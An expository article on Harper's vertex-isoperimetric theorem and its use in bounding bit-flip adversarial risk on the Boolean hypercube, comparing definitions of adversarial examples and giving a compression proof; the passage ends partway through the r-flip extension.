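# Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem and bit-flip adversarial examples on the Boolean hypercube

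## Binary inputs, bit flips and error regions

Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem is a result in combinatorics about how much a set of n-bit strings grows when we add every string that differs from some member in only a few positions. It identifies the sets of a given size that grow least. Harper (1966) proved it in the setting of graph theory in *Optimal numberings and isoperimetric problems on graphs*. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) applied it to machine learning in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. They took the set to be the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and obtained a limit on how well any classifier can withstand an adversary who flips bits.

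The term "isoperimetric" comes from geometry, where the classical problem is to find the plane figure with the largest area for a given perimeter. The answer is a disc. Harper's theorem is the counterpart for binary strings, with a Hamming ball (defined below) in place of the disc. "Vertex" means that a set's boundary is measured by counting strings, which are the vertices of a graph, rather than the edges that lead out of the set.

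### Strings, distances and balls

Many classifiers work on yes-or-no features, such as whether a program requests a certain permission or whether a text contains a certain word. With n such features, an input is a string of n zeros and ones. The set of all 2^n strings is the Boolean hypercube, {0,1}^n. Combinatorialists often write it as Q_n, as Karamanlis and Kravaris (2026) do in *Metric embeddings of cubes into dense subsets of cubes*. For n = 3 the eight strings are the corners of an ordinary cube, and an edge joins two corners when their strings differ in one bit.

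The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 000 and 011 are at distance 2, because it takes two bit flips to turn one into the other. Two strings of length n are at most distance n apart.

A Hamming ball of radius r consists of all strings within distance r of one centre. In three bits, the ball of radius 1 around 000 contains 000, 100, 010 and 001, which is half the cube. In n bits, a ball of radius r has C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,r) members, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n positions to flip.

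Under the uniform distribution, every string has the same probability, 2^−n. The measure of a set is the probability that a random input falls in it. For uniform inputs, this is the number of strings in the set divided by 2^n. Diochnos and colleagues call this quantity the set's volume.

### The error region and its expansion

A classifier is a function h that assigns a label to every string. The ground truth is a function c that gives the correct label. The error region E is the set of strings x for which h(x) ≠ c(x), and its measure is the classifier's error rate.

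For example, suppose the correct label of a three-bit string is its majority bit, so that c(110) = 1 and c(100) = 0, and the classifier outputs the first bit. The classifier is right on six of the eight strings. It is wrong on 100, where it outputs 1 but the majority is 0, and on 011, where it outputs 0 but the majority is 1. The error region is therefore {100, 011}, with measure 2/8, or 25%.

Now let an adversary change one bit of the input before the classifier receives it. The string 000 causes no trouble as it stands, but flipping its first bit gives 100, an error. From 110 the adversary gets to the same place by flipping the second bit. In fact every one of the eight strings is either in the error region or one flip away from it, so a 25% error rate becomes 100%. (Flipping the first bit of 110 changes the prediction too, but the majority changes along with it and the classifier is still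 right. Whether a case like that should count as a successful attack depends on the definition of an adversarial example.)

The r-expansion E_r of the error region E is the set of all strings within r flips of E. An input belongs to E_r exactly when an adversary can, by flipping at most r bits, turn it into a string that the classifier gets wrong. The measure of E_r is therefore the error rate under attack, and the problem is to determine how fast it rises with r.

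The number of strings within one flip of E depends on which strings E contains as well as how many. Suppose a second classifier also errs on two strings, but on the neighbours 000 and 001. Their one-flip neighbourhoods overlap, so only six of the eight strings are within one flip of an error.

| Error region | Measure | Within 1 flip | Within 2 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 011 | 2/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
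| 000 and 001 | 2/8 | 6/8 | 8/8 |
| 000 alone | 1/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 |

For a real classifier with thousands of input bits, nobody can list every point in the error region. One may have a decent estimate of the region's measure without knowing its shape. A guarantee that holds whatever the shape must cover the one least favourable to the adversary, which is the one that expands most slowly. Harper's theorem identifies this shape. As Przykucki and Roberts (2018) state in *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube*, Hamming balls have the smallest closed neighbourhoods (1-expansions) among all sets of a fixed size.

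### Why the square root of n appears

Layer k consists of the C(n,k) strings with exactly k ones, so the layers near the middle are vastly bigger than those at the ends. Each bit of a uniformly random string has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. Since the bits are independent, the number of ones has mean n/2, variance n/4 and standard deviation √n/2. It follows a binomial distribution, which for large n is very nearly a bell curve, so about 95% of all strings lie within two standard deviations, or √n layers, of the middle.

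| n | Mean number of ones | Standard deviation | Band with about 95% of strings | √n as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 40 to 60 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 4,900 to 5,100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 499,000 to 501,000 | 0.1% |

The same is true for any vertex, not just the all-zeros string. Bar and Pozdnyakov (2024), in *High Dimensional Space Oddity*, pick an arbitrary vertex as a pole and define a vertex's latitude by the number of coordinates in which it differs from the pole. The latitudes follow the same binomial distribution, and almost all vertices lie in a thin slab around the equator.

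Suppose n = 10,000 and the error region consists of all strings with at most 4,900 ones. This is a Hamming ball around the all-zeros string and has a measure of roughly 2.3%. A string with 4,950 ones is 50 flips away from it, since the adversary has to turn 50 ones into zeros. Each extra flip in the budget adds one more layer to the expansion. With 100 flips, or 1% of the bits, the expansion contains every string with at most 5,000 ones, which is slightly over half of all strings. With 200 flips, or 2% of the bits, it contains about 98%.

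An adversary has to choose which positions to flip, because the same number of random flips hardly moves a typical string towards the error region. If someone flips 100 positions at random, about as many zeros become ones as ones become zeros, so the number of ones usually changes by only about 10.

Far fewer than √n flips would not be enough in this example. Even the largest layer holds only about 0.8/√n of all strings, which is 0.8% when n is 10,000, so covering half of all strings takes a number of layers proportional to √n. *Better Gap-Hamming Lower Bounds via Better Round Elimination* (2009), a paper on communication complexity, contrasts this with the sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, most points lie within roughly 1/√n of any set of measure one half. This bound does not carry over to bit strings by rescaling. When the hypercube is scaled to fit on that sphere, a single flip moves a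 string by 2/√n, but one flip is still not enough, because the strings with fewer than n/2 ones make up roughly half the cube and very few of the others are one flip away from them.

### The question and the short answer

Given an error region E of measure 1%, we want to find a number of flips r large enough that E_r has measure at least 1/2, 99%, or whatever share of inputs matters in the application.

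If inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits and the error rate is a constant such as 1%, a number of bit flips proportional to √n is enough to reach the error region from a typical input, for any classifier and any ground truth. With a 1% error rate, at least half of all inputs are within about 1.17√n flips of the error region.

For 10,000 bits this means 117 flips, even though two random strings of that length differ in about 5,000 places. The number is so small because 1% of 2^10,000 strings is still a huge number of strings, and no arrangement of that many leaves most of the others far from all of them. This is an instance of concentration of measure, the property of a space that every set of non-negligible measure lies close to almost all of its points.

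The result depends on both assumptions, as two extreme cases show. If the classifier errs on exactly one of the 2^n strings, half of all inputs are about n/2 or more flips from that error, so the square-root bound no longer holds. If h equals c everywhere, there is no error region, and no number of flips can produce an error.

The assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed matters just as much. Suppose the inputs are all zeros 99% of the time and all ones 1% of the time, and the classifier fails only on the all-ones string. The error rate is 1% as before, but an adversary who starts from the common input has to flip every bit. Real data lie somewhere between this example and the uniform distribution. An error rate on a test set of real files is therefore a different quantity from the one in the answer above, which is the fraction misclassified among all possible strings, the overwhelming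 majority of which correspond to no file anyone has ever produced.

### How the question arose

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied, typically one too small for a person to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable still got the right label about half the time, whereas much smaller changes tailored to the network reduced its accuracy to zero. Work on evading classifiers is older, as Diochnos and colleagues point out, but it was these near-identical pairs of original and altered images that attracted wide interest.

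Many early explanations of adversarial examples blamed a flaw in the networks or their training. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) suggested that a small error rate in a high-dimensional space might be enough by itself. They tested this on an artificial task, telling which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a directed search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

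They then proved that on the inner sphere the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n for any model with a constant error rate. The proof rests on an isoperimetric inequality in which spherical caps are the sets that stay furthest from everything else. In high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the sphere's surface reaches almost to the equator, much as the ball of strings with at most 4,900 ones reaches almost to the middle layer. (Later papers sometimes quote the sphere bound as order √n. This is a matter of scale, since it fits a sphere of radius n instead of 1.)

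Diochnos and colleagues made the same argument for binary inputs, replacing caps with Hamming balls and the inequality on the sphere with Harper's theorem, in a form sharpened by Nigmatullin in 1967. They acknowledged that their result, like the other bounds of the time, covers specific distributions and not those that generate images or voices. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, the same three researchers (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) then showed that order √n changes suffice for every product distribution, meaning any distribution with independent coordinates, though with worse constants than the isoperimetric theorem gives.

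It is unsettled how much of this explains the failures of actual systems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the same pictures at many resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class of image occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space, contrary to what most of the concentration arguments assume. Adversarial examples still became easier to construct, and the researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the architecture is mainly responsible.

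### The steps of an assessment

A reader can work out a bound of this kind, or judge a claim that relies on one, by taking the following steps in order.

1. Decide what counts as a successful attack. The √n bound is about reaching the error region, and other common definitions can give different numbers for the same classifier.
2. Use Harper's theorem to find the least that an error region of the given measure can expand.
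3. Turn the error rate, the number of bits and the target share of inputs into a flip budget.
4. Consider the shape of the error region if anything is known about it. A region that looks nothing like a ball may need far fewer flips.
5. Try the reasoning on a learned rule simple enough to analyse completely, such as a conjunction of a few bits.
6. Ask whether an adversary could find the flips in a reasonable time. The theorem guarantees only that they exist.
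7. Test whether the real inputs are spread out enough for the bound, or something like it, to carry over.
8. Bring in the constraints of the application. A malware author cannot flip a bit if doing so breaks the program, and someone who edits a text usually has to preserve its meaning.

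## Choosing what counts as an adversarial example

In the three-bit majority example, flipping the first bit of 110 changes both the prediction and the correct label. Some researchers would count this as a successful attack and others would not, but both call what they measure "adversarial risk". Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the field has no universally agreed definition of the term.

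Diochnos and colleagues point out that three theoretical results from 2018 use three different definitions of an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues, working on the sphere, required the classifier to be wrong about the perturbed input. Fawzi and colleagues, working with Gaussian inputs, required only that the prediction change. Schmidt and colleagues compared the prediction for the perturbed input with the label of the original input. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that authors often confuse these definitions and then make claims that only seem to contradict each other.

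### Three comparisons and a stricter hybrid

The adversary flips at most r bits of an input x to get x'. Definitions of an adversarial example all use h(x'), the classifier's prediction on the altered input, but differ in what they compare it with.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Name used by Gourdeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error-region | h(x') ≠ c(x') | exact-in-the-ball |
| Prediction-change | h(x') ≠ h(x) | none |
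| Corrupted-instance | h(x') ≠ c(x) | constant-in-the-ball |

The names in the last column come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019). "Exact" means that h must equal c at every string in the Hamming ball of radius r around x. "Constant" means that h must give every string in that ball the same label, c(x).

Each definition yields two quantities. The error-region risk is the probability that a random input x has a successful x' within the flip budget:

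Risk_r(h, c) = Pr[ some x' within r flips of x has h(x') ≠ c(x') ]

The average robustness has no budget. It is the expected number of flips to the nearest success:

Rob(h, c) = E[ smallest number of flips from x to an x' with h(x') ≠ c(x') ]

Replacing c(x') by h(x) or by c(x) gives the formulas for the other two definitions. If no successful x' exists, the average robustness is infinite. Otherwise it equals the sum of 1 − Risk_r over r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, because an input that needs five flips cannot be attacked successfully with budgets 0 to 4 and so is counted five times. These definitions depend only on whether a suitable x' exists, and an adversary with limited computing time may be unable to find it.

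Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, set a stricter test. The classifier must be right on x, the flips must leave the true label unchanged, and the classifier must be wrong on x'. An input that the classifier already gets wrong does not count, since they regard it as an ordinary error that the adversary did not cause. Diochnos and colleagues call this the "strong" definition and describe it as a hybrid of the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, but it counts an already misclassified input as attacked with zero changes.

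### A worked example with two bits

Let the correct label be the first bit, c = x1, and let the classifier output x1 AND x2. The classifier is wrong only on 10, where it outputs 0 instead of 1. The table gives the outcome for an adversary with one flip and the string that makes the attack succeed.

| Input | c | h | Error-region | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
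| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes, by 10 | no | no | no |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | no | yes, by 11 | yes, by 11 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | yes, already wrong | yes, by 11 | yes, already wrong | no, already wrong |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes, by 10 | yes, by 10 | yes, by 10 | yes, by 10 |
| Risk, one flip | | | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Risk, no flips | | | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

All three main definitions give a risk of 3/4, but the inputs at risk differ. The only safe input is 01 under the error-region definition and 00 under the other two.

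Flipping the first bit of 00 gives 10, whose correct label is 1, but the classifier still answers 0. This is a real mistake, but a test that looks for changed predictions cannot detect it, because the prediction should have changed and did not. Flipping the first bit of 01 gives 11, and both the correct label and the prediction change to 1. Two of the definitions count this as a successful attack, even though the classifier's answer is right.

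With no flips, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks both equal the ordinary error rate of 1/4. The prediction-change risk is 0 for any classifier, because an unaltered input always gets the same prediction. The average robustness is 1 flip under the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions and 1.25 flips under the prediction-change definition. Comparing only the one-flip risks would miss these differences, because those risks are the same under all three definitions.

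### When the definitions agree

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are closely related. Under the corrupted-instance definition, an input counts against the classifier if the classifier gets it wrong to begin with or if some string within the budget gets a different prediction. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) splits the risk into these two parts. The corrupted-instance risk is therefore at least as large as the prediction-change risk and exceeds it by at most the error rate. With a 1% error rate, the two differ by at most one percentage point, and they are equal if the classifier is right on every original input.

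The error-region risk agrees with the corrupted-instance risk if no change within the budget alters the true label, so that c(x') = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity". If the classifier is also right on all the original inputs, all three definitions agree.

Truth proximity is often reasonable for photographs, because a change too small to notice does not turn a boat into a dog. It is less safe for handwritten digits. In the doctoral thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) points to written threes that someone could easily turn into eights. Suggala and colleagues show altered images, one kind with 4.5% of the pixels changed, whose true label arguably differs from the original's.

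On the full Boolean hypercube, the condition that no single flip changes the true label can hold everywhere only if all 2^n strings have the same label, because single flips connect every string to every other. Requiring the classifier to be right on every input doesn't help, because under the uniform distribution it leaves no error region to expand. These conditions therefore cannot usefully reconcile the definitions in the setting where Harper's theorem applies.

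### Classifiers that make no mistakes

A classifier with h = c everywhere has no error region, so its error-region risk is zero at every budget and its average robustness is infinite.

Under the other two definitions, a perfect classifier can have a risk of 1. Suppose the correct label is the parity of the input, 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a classifier that computes parity without error changes its prediction after any one flip. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are therefore both 1 with a budget of one. Gourdeau notes that a classifier that always answers 0 has a corrupted-instance risk of only 1/2, since it is wrong on half the inputs and no flip changes its answer. Training a model to minimise this risk would therefore favour the constant classifier over the correct one.

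Parity is an extreme case, but ordinary rules have the same problem. A spam filter might first let through every message from a known sender, then block any remaining message that mentions a lottery. If these rules are correct by definition and the inputs are uniformly random, half of all inputs mention a lottery, and for each of these, switching the "known sender" bit changes the correct answer. The perfect filter therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of at least 1/2 after one flip. Gourdeau gives this bound for every list of rules that begins this way. As the flip budget grows towards n, the classifier that minimises the corrupted-instance risk becomes a constant function, whereas the one that minimises the error-region risk is always the ground truth.

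### The dispute over which to use

Under the error-region definition, a successful attack is always a real mistake. Diochnos and colleagues make it their default for this reason. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it, because they think the adversary's power should come from making the classifier disagree with the truth. But applying the definition requires knowing c(x'), and a test set contains correct labels only for the original inputs. With 10,000 bits and a budget of two flips, there are about 50 million strings around each input, none of them labelled. In some of their work, Gourdeau and colleagues assume that a learner can query an oracle for the label of any string it chooses, an idealised version of asking an expert.

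Even an expert could not label some strings. Suppose two bits record the same fact, so they are equal in every real input. A string in which they differ describes nothing, and Gourdeau doubts that it is fair to demand good performance on it. An example from the 2019 paper shows how much such strings can affect a classifier's risk. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every real input, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. These two candidates cannot be distinguished using real data, but they disagree once either of those bits is flipped. A classifier that outputs the first bit is right on every real input under both candidates. After one flip, however, its error-region risk is 0% if the true label is the first bit and 100% if it is the second. Every classifier has a risk of at least 50% under one of the two candidates.

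Two theorems on whether "robust learning" is possible can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct, because they define adversarial examples differently. Gourdeau and colleagues extended the example to prove that, under the error-region definition with one flip allowed, no nontrivial class of functions can be learned efficiently for every input distribution. Such guarantees do exist under the corrupted-instance definition, and Gourdeau's thesis credits them to Montasser and colleagues.

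The corrupted-instance definition is very useful because people can measure it with the label of each test input, the classifier and a method of attack. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), researchers on image classifiers define robust accuracy in this way, as the fraction of test images for which no small perturbation makes the prediction differ from the original image's label. Since nobody can check every perturbation, they run several strong attacks and count an image as robust if all of them fail. The measured figure can therefore overstate the true robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded. Liu defines all three notions but mostly uses corrupted-instance and prediction-change, because the true class of a perturbed input is usually unknown. The corrupted-instance definition also makes sense where no ground-truth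 function exists, for instance when two identical inputs can have different labels.

The weakness of corrupted-instance risk is that it can penalize a classifier for giving the correct label. Pydi and Jog note that even the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable label for every input and so has the lowest possible error rate, can have a positive corrupted-instance risk. The risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least twice the budget apart. If they are closer, the balls around two differently labelled inputs overlap, and any label the classifier gives a string in the overlap is wrong for one of those inputs.

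Suggala and colleagues argue that this penalty is behind the well-known claim that a classifier has to give up accuracy to gain robustness. People are both accurate and robust at recognising images, they argue, so a proof that nobody can be both must use the wrong measure. If two nearby inputs have different true labels, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, and the usual definitions penalise it for doing so. They proved that a classifier that minimises the error rate plus any multiple of the risk under their hybrid definition is still a Bayes classifier, so the conflict disappears. Without the requirement that the true label stay the same, their proof needs the extra assumption that inputs within the budget of a label change have probability zero. The result is about the best classifier among all possible functions, and does not guarantee that a training method working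 from limited data will find one that is both accurate and robust.

Another fix still requires a constant prediction around each point but lets the radius vary. Chowdhury and Urner show that a fixed radius only slightly too large can make the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of the probability mass. They propose that a classifier should hold its prediction constant around x only as far as the Bayes classifier does. The Bayes classifier then incurs no extra loss from the robustness requirement, and for parity the required radius would be zero everywhere. Nobody can compute this radius from data alone, so they substitute a fraction (at most half in their main results) of the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label. They developed the argument further in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022). The substitute is practical,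 but with few examples the nearest one with a different label may be far away even when the true boundary is close.

The penalty is sometimes appropriate. Suppose a transmission fault flips a bit in a patient's record. The doctor wants the diagnosis that fits the patient, not the damaged record. If the two diagnoses differ, even a perfect classifier of records will get the patient's diagnosis wrong. Corrupted-instance risk is then the right measure, and a perfect classifier's risk reflects how much information the fault destroyed.

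### What Harper's theorem gives under each definition

Diochnos and colleagues state their bound, about 1.17√n flips to get from 1% of inputs to half, for the error-region definition only.

The theorem also applies to prediction changes, but the result has little to do with mistakes. Suppose a classifier gives the label 1 to exactly half of all strings. If more than 1% of strings were further than 1.17√n flips from every string labelled 1, then the strings within 1.17√n flips of those strings would make up more than half of the hypercube. At least one of them would be labelled 1, which is a contradiction. So at most 1% of strings are that far from the label 1, and likewise at most 1% are that far from the label 0. An adversary with 1.17√n flips can therefore change the prediction on at least 98% of inputs.

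This argument does not depend on the error rate, so it applies even to a perfect classifier and to the ground truth itself. If the true labels are evenly split, then at least 98% of inputs are within 1.17√n flips of an input with a different *true* label, and a classifier that made the same prediction for both inputs would be wrong on one of them. The bound is trivial for prediction change because it describes how close together two large sets of bit strings must be, whatever the classifier's accuracy. The corrupted-instance risk is at least as high as the prediction-change risk, so it is also at least 98% for any evenly split classifier, and this is not evidence of a fault either.

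The error-region result can count attacks that many people would not call adversarial examples. Suppose 1% of all strings are truly malicious and a detector never raises an alarm. Its error region is the set of malicious strings, so its error rate is 1%, and with 1.17√n flips the error-region risk is at least 50%. For nearly all of the inputs counted in that risk, the adversary turns a harmless string into a malicious one, which the detector then misses. The prediction-change risk is 0 at every budget because the prediction never changes. The corrupted-instance risk stays at 1%, and the hybrid risk is also 0. The √n bound by itself leaves open the possibility that all the attacks it guarantees are of this kind.

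A little more information does rule it out. Suppose there are two labels, and misses and false alarms each make up at least 0.5% of all strings. By Harper's theorem, at least 99% of strings are within about 2.45√n flips of a miss, and at least 99% are within the same distance of a false alarm. So at most 1% of inputs are malicious and too far from a miss, and at most 1% are harmless and too far from a false alarm. For the remaining inputs, at least 98% of the total, the adversary can reach a misclassified string with the same true label as the original. Excluding the inputs that were misclassified from the start gives the hybrid risk, which is at least 97% when the total error rate is 1%. With 10,000 bits, this takes about 245 flips instead of 117.

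### Which definition to use

Gourdeau advises choosing a definition to suit the learning problem. The choice depends mostly on whether the changes the adversary is allowed to make can alter the right answer.

If the allowed flips cannot change the true label, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks are equal, and the corrupted-instance version is the better one to use because it can be estimated from a test set alone. This can happen because the classes are far apart, or because the adversary has to preserve something, as a malware author has to keep the program working. The second kind of restriction also rules out some of the flips that Harper's theorem assumes are allowed, so the √n bound no longer follows automatically.

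The error-region definition is the right one for claims about wrong answers when the adversary's changes can alter the right answer. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) choose it in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* because their problems have considerable probability mass near the boundary between the labels, as with uniformly random bit strings. The hybrid is suitable for counting only the harm that the adversary adds without changing the right answer. The corrupted-instance definition is suitable when the original input is what matters and x' is just a damaged copy of it. Prediction-change is suitable when stability is itself the goal or when no labels exist, but reports should include the error rate too, since a classifier that gives every input the same label gets a perfect score.

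Evaluating someone else's claim requires checking that the bound and the measurement use the same comparison. A paper might cite the 1.17√n bound, which compares h(x') with c(x'), and then support it with robust accuracy on a test set, which compares h(x') with c(x). The two numbers can differ greatly, as Diochnos and colleagues found for conjunctions learned from random examples. Neither is evidence for the other unless the true label stays fixed within the flip budget.

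## Harper's theorem and why Hamming balls expand least

To bound the error-region risk of every classifier with a given error rate, we need to know how little an error set of that size can expand. Leader (2025), in *Intersecting Families*, starts from the same problem for graphs in general, where balls are good candidates for sets with a small boundary. On the hypercube, balls have the smallest boundary for their size, though this is not true in every graph. Harper's theorem also gives the best set for sizes that no ball has.

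### The exact statement

In four bits, a ball of radius 1 has 5 members and a ball of radius 2 has 11, so a set of 8 strings cannot be a ball. A reasonable attempt is to take the ball of radius 1 around 0000 and add three strings with two ones, but the choice of those three affects how many neighbors the set has. If we add 1100, 1010 and 1001, turning another zero into a one in any of them leads only to 1110, 1101 and 1011, so the set and its neighbors make up 14 of the 16 strings. If we add 1100, 1010 and 0110 instead, the same step also leads to 0111, and the total is 15.

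The simplicial order settles such choices. It lists strings with fewer ones before strings with more. Among strings with equally many ones, x comes before y if x has a 1 at the first position where they differ. For three bits the order is 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111. The first m strings form an initial segment, which is either a ball around the all-zeros string or such a ball plus part of the next layer.

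The closed neighbourhood N(A) of a set A is its 1-expansion, and |A| is the number of strings in A. Harper's theorem is the following statement.

If A is any set of n-bit strings, and I is the initial segment of the simplicial order with |I| = |A|, then |N(A)| ≥ |N(I)|.

The three-bit cube is small enough to check by hand. Here are three ways to choose four of its eight strings.

| Set | Shape | Strings within 1 flip |
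|---|---|---|
| 000, 100, 010, 001 | ball of radius 1 | 7 (all but 111) |
| 000, 100, 010, 110 | face (last bit 0) | 8 |
| 000, 110, 101, 011 | even number of ones | 8 |

There are 70 sets of four strings. A set misses a string v only if it contains neither v nor any of its three neighbours. That leaves exactly four strings, which form the ball of radius 1 around the string opposite v. So the eight balls reach seven strings each, and the other 62 sets reach all eight.

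The shapes rank differently if we count the edges that leave a set instead of the strings just outside it (its vertex boundary). The lecture notes *Isoperimetric inequalities* point out that six edges leave the ball in the table and only four leave the face. *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (2026) has an edge inequality that holds with equality for a face of any hypercube. The vertex boundary is the relevant measure here because an adversary needs only one flip that works.

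### Proof by compression

Keevash and Long (2018) write in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* that every proof of Harper's theorem they know of uses some form of compression, which replaces a set, step by step, with simpler sets of the same size whose boundaries are no larger. The proof below follows *Isoperimetric inequalities* and adds the last calculation, which those notes leave as an exercise.

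The proof is by induction on n. The one-bit case is trivial because both single-string sets reach the whole cube. We now assume that the theorem holds for n − 1 bits.

The argument uses the fact that the closed neighbourhood of an initial segment is again an initial segment. Suppose I contains every string with fewer than k ones and the first few strings with exactly k. Then N(I) contains every string with at most k ones. A string z with k + 1 ones belongs to N(I) exactly when changing one of its ones to a zero gives a member of I. Changing the last one gives the earliest of these strings in the order, so it is enough to check that string. Changing the last one to a zero in each of two such strings z never reverses their order. So if z belongs to N(I), every earlier string with k + 1 ones does too.

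Now take any set A and any position i, and split A in two. Let P contain the members of A with a 0 in position i, and Q those with a 1, in both cases with that bit removed. P and Q are sets of (n − 1)-bit strings. A string with a 0 in position i can be within one flip of A in two ways. Its other bits may form a member of N(P), so that any flip happens elsewhere, or they may form a member of Q, so that the flip happens at i itself. The same reasoning applies to strings with a 1 there, which gives

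|N(A)| = |N(P) ∪ Q| + |N(Q) ∪ P|.

To compress A at position i, replace P with the initial segment P* of the same size in n − 1 bits, replace Q with Q* in the same way, and put the removed bits back. The new set A* has as many members as A. By the induction assumption, |N(P*)| ≤ |N(P)|. Since N(P*) and Q* are both initial segments, one of them contains the other, and their union is no bigger than the larger of the two:

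|N(P*) ∪ Q*| = max(|N(P*)|, |Q*|) ≤ max(|N(P)|, |Q|) ≤ |N(P) ∪ Q|.

The other term behaves the same way, so |N(A*)| ≤ |N(A)|. Compression helps because it gives each half the smallest possible neighbourhood within its own smaller cube and lines up the two halves, so that the strings reached from one half overlap as much as possible with the other half.

For example, splitting the four strings with an even number of ones at the first bit gives P = {00, 11} and Q = {10, 01}. The first two strings in the two-bit order are 00 and 10, so P* and Q* are both {00, 10}, and the compressed set is {000, 010, 100, 110}, which is the face from the table.

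We compress at one position after another. To show that this process ends, we number the strings by their place in the simplicial order and add up the numbers of the set's members. Each compression that changes the set moves members to earlier places, which lowers the sum. The sum is a positive integer, so it can fall only finitely many times. We therefore reach a set that no compression changes, with the same size as A and a neighbourhood no larger than A's.

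This set is not always an initial segment. For example, the face {000, 100, 010, 110} stays the same under compression at each of its three positions, but it skips 001.

Suppose a set B is fully compressed but is not an initial segment. Then B contains some string y but not some earlier string x. If x and y had the same bit at some position i, they would lie in the same half of the split at i. The part of B in that half is an initial segment of the half, so it could not contain y without x. Hence x and y differ at every position, and y is the complement of x.

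Suppose a third string z lies between x and y in the order. If z is in B, the same argument shows that z is the complement of x, which is y. If z is not in B, it is the complement of y, which is x. Either way z is not a third string, so x and y are consecutive. The same reasoning shows that B contains everything before x and nothing after y. Taking complements reverses the simplicial order, so the only consecutive strings that are complements of each other are the two in the middle. B is therefore the first half of the order with its last string replaced by the next one, and there is only one such set for each n.

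It remains to compare B with the first half of the order, which has the same size.

- If n = 2k + 1, the first half is the ball of radius k, and it reaches every string with at most k + 1 ones. For k ≥ 1, B reaches these strings too: a string with k + 1 ones has k + 1 neighbours with k ones, and only one of those can be missing from B. In addition, B contains y, which has k + 1 ones, and from y it reaches k strings with k + 2 ones. So B reaches k more strings than the ball.
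- If n = 2k, the first half consists of all strings with fewer than k ones and those with k ones that start with a 1. The same kind of count shows that B reaches k − 1 more strings.

In three bits, this gives 8 strings reached from the face and 7 from the ball. In four bits, it gives the 15 and 14 from the example at the start. B always reaches at least as many strings as the initial segment, which completes the proof.

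### From one flip to r flips

Harper's theorem as stated covers one bit flip, but an adversary may have hundreds. We can apply the theorem repeatedly because N(I) is also an initial segment. Write A_r and I_r for the r-expansions of A and I, and suppose |A_r| ≥ |I_r|. By Harper's theorem, the next expansion of A is at least as large as the neighbourhood of the initial segment of size |A_r|. That segment contains I_r, so its neighbourhood contains I_(r+1). Hence |A_(r+1)| ≥ |I_(r+1)|, and by induction initial segments expand least for every flip budget.

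To use this, we need the size of I_r. Diochnos and colleagues express it with a function called BSize, for "ball size". BSize(k, λ) is the measure of all strings with fewer than k ones plus a fraction λ of those with exactly k ones, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1:

BSize(k, λ) = 2^−n × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k−1) + λ·C(n,k)].

Every measure from 0 up to but not including 1 corresponds to exactly one pair (k, λ). For a ball, λ is 0 and k is one more than the radius. The bound for adversarial examples is then as follows. If the error region is not empty and has measure BSize(k, λ), then

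Risk_r(h, c) ≥ BSize(k + r, λ).

(If k + r exceeds n, the right-hand side is 1.) Each flip raises k by one and leaves λ unchanged. For the earlier ball of strings with at most 4,900 ones out of 10,000, k is 4,901. A budget of 100 flips gives BSize(5,001, 0), which is exactly the measure of that ball's expansion.

When λ is not 0, we have to show that a partly filled layer fills at least the same fraction of the layer above it. Let T be a set of strings with exactly k ones that makes up a fraction λ of its layer. Count the ways to start in T and turn a single zero into a one. Each member of T has n − k zeros, so there are |T|(n − k) ways. A string with k + 1 ones can come from at most k + 1 members of T. The number of strings reached in the next layer is therefore at least

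|T| × (n − k)/(k + 1) = λ × C(n,k) × (n − k)/(k + 1) = λ × C(n,k+1).

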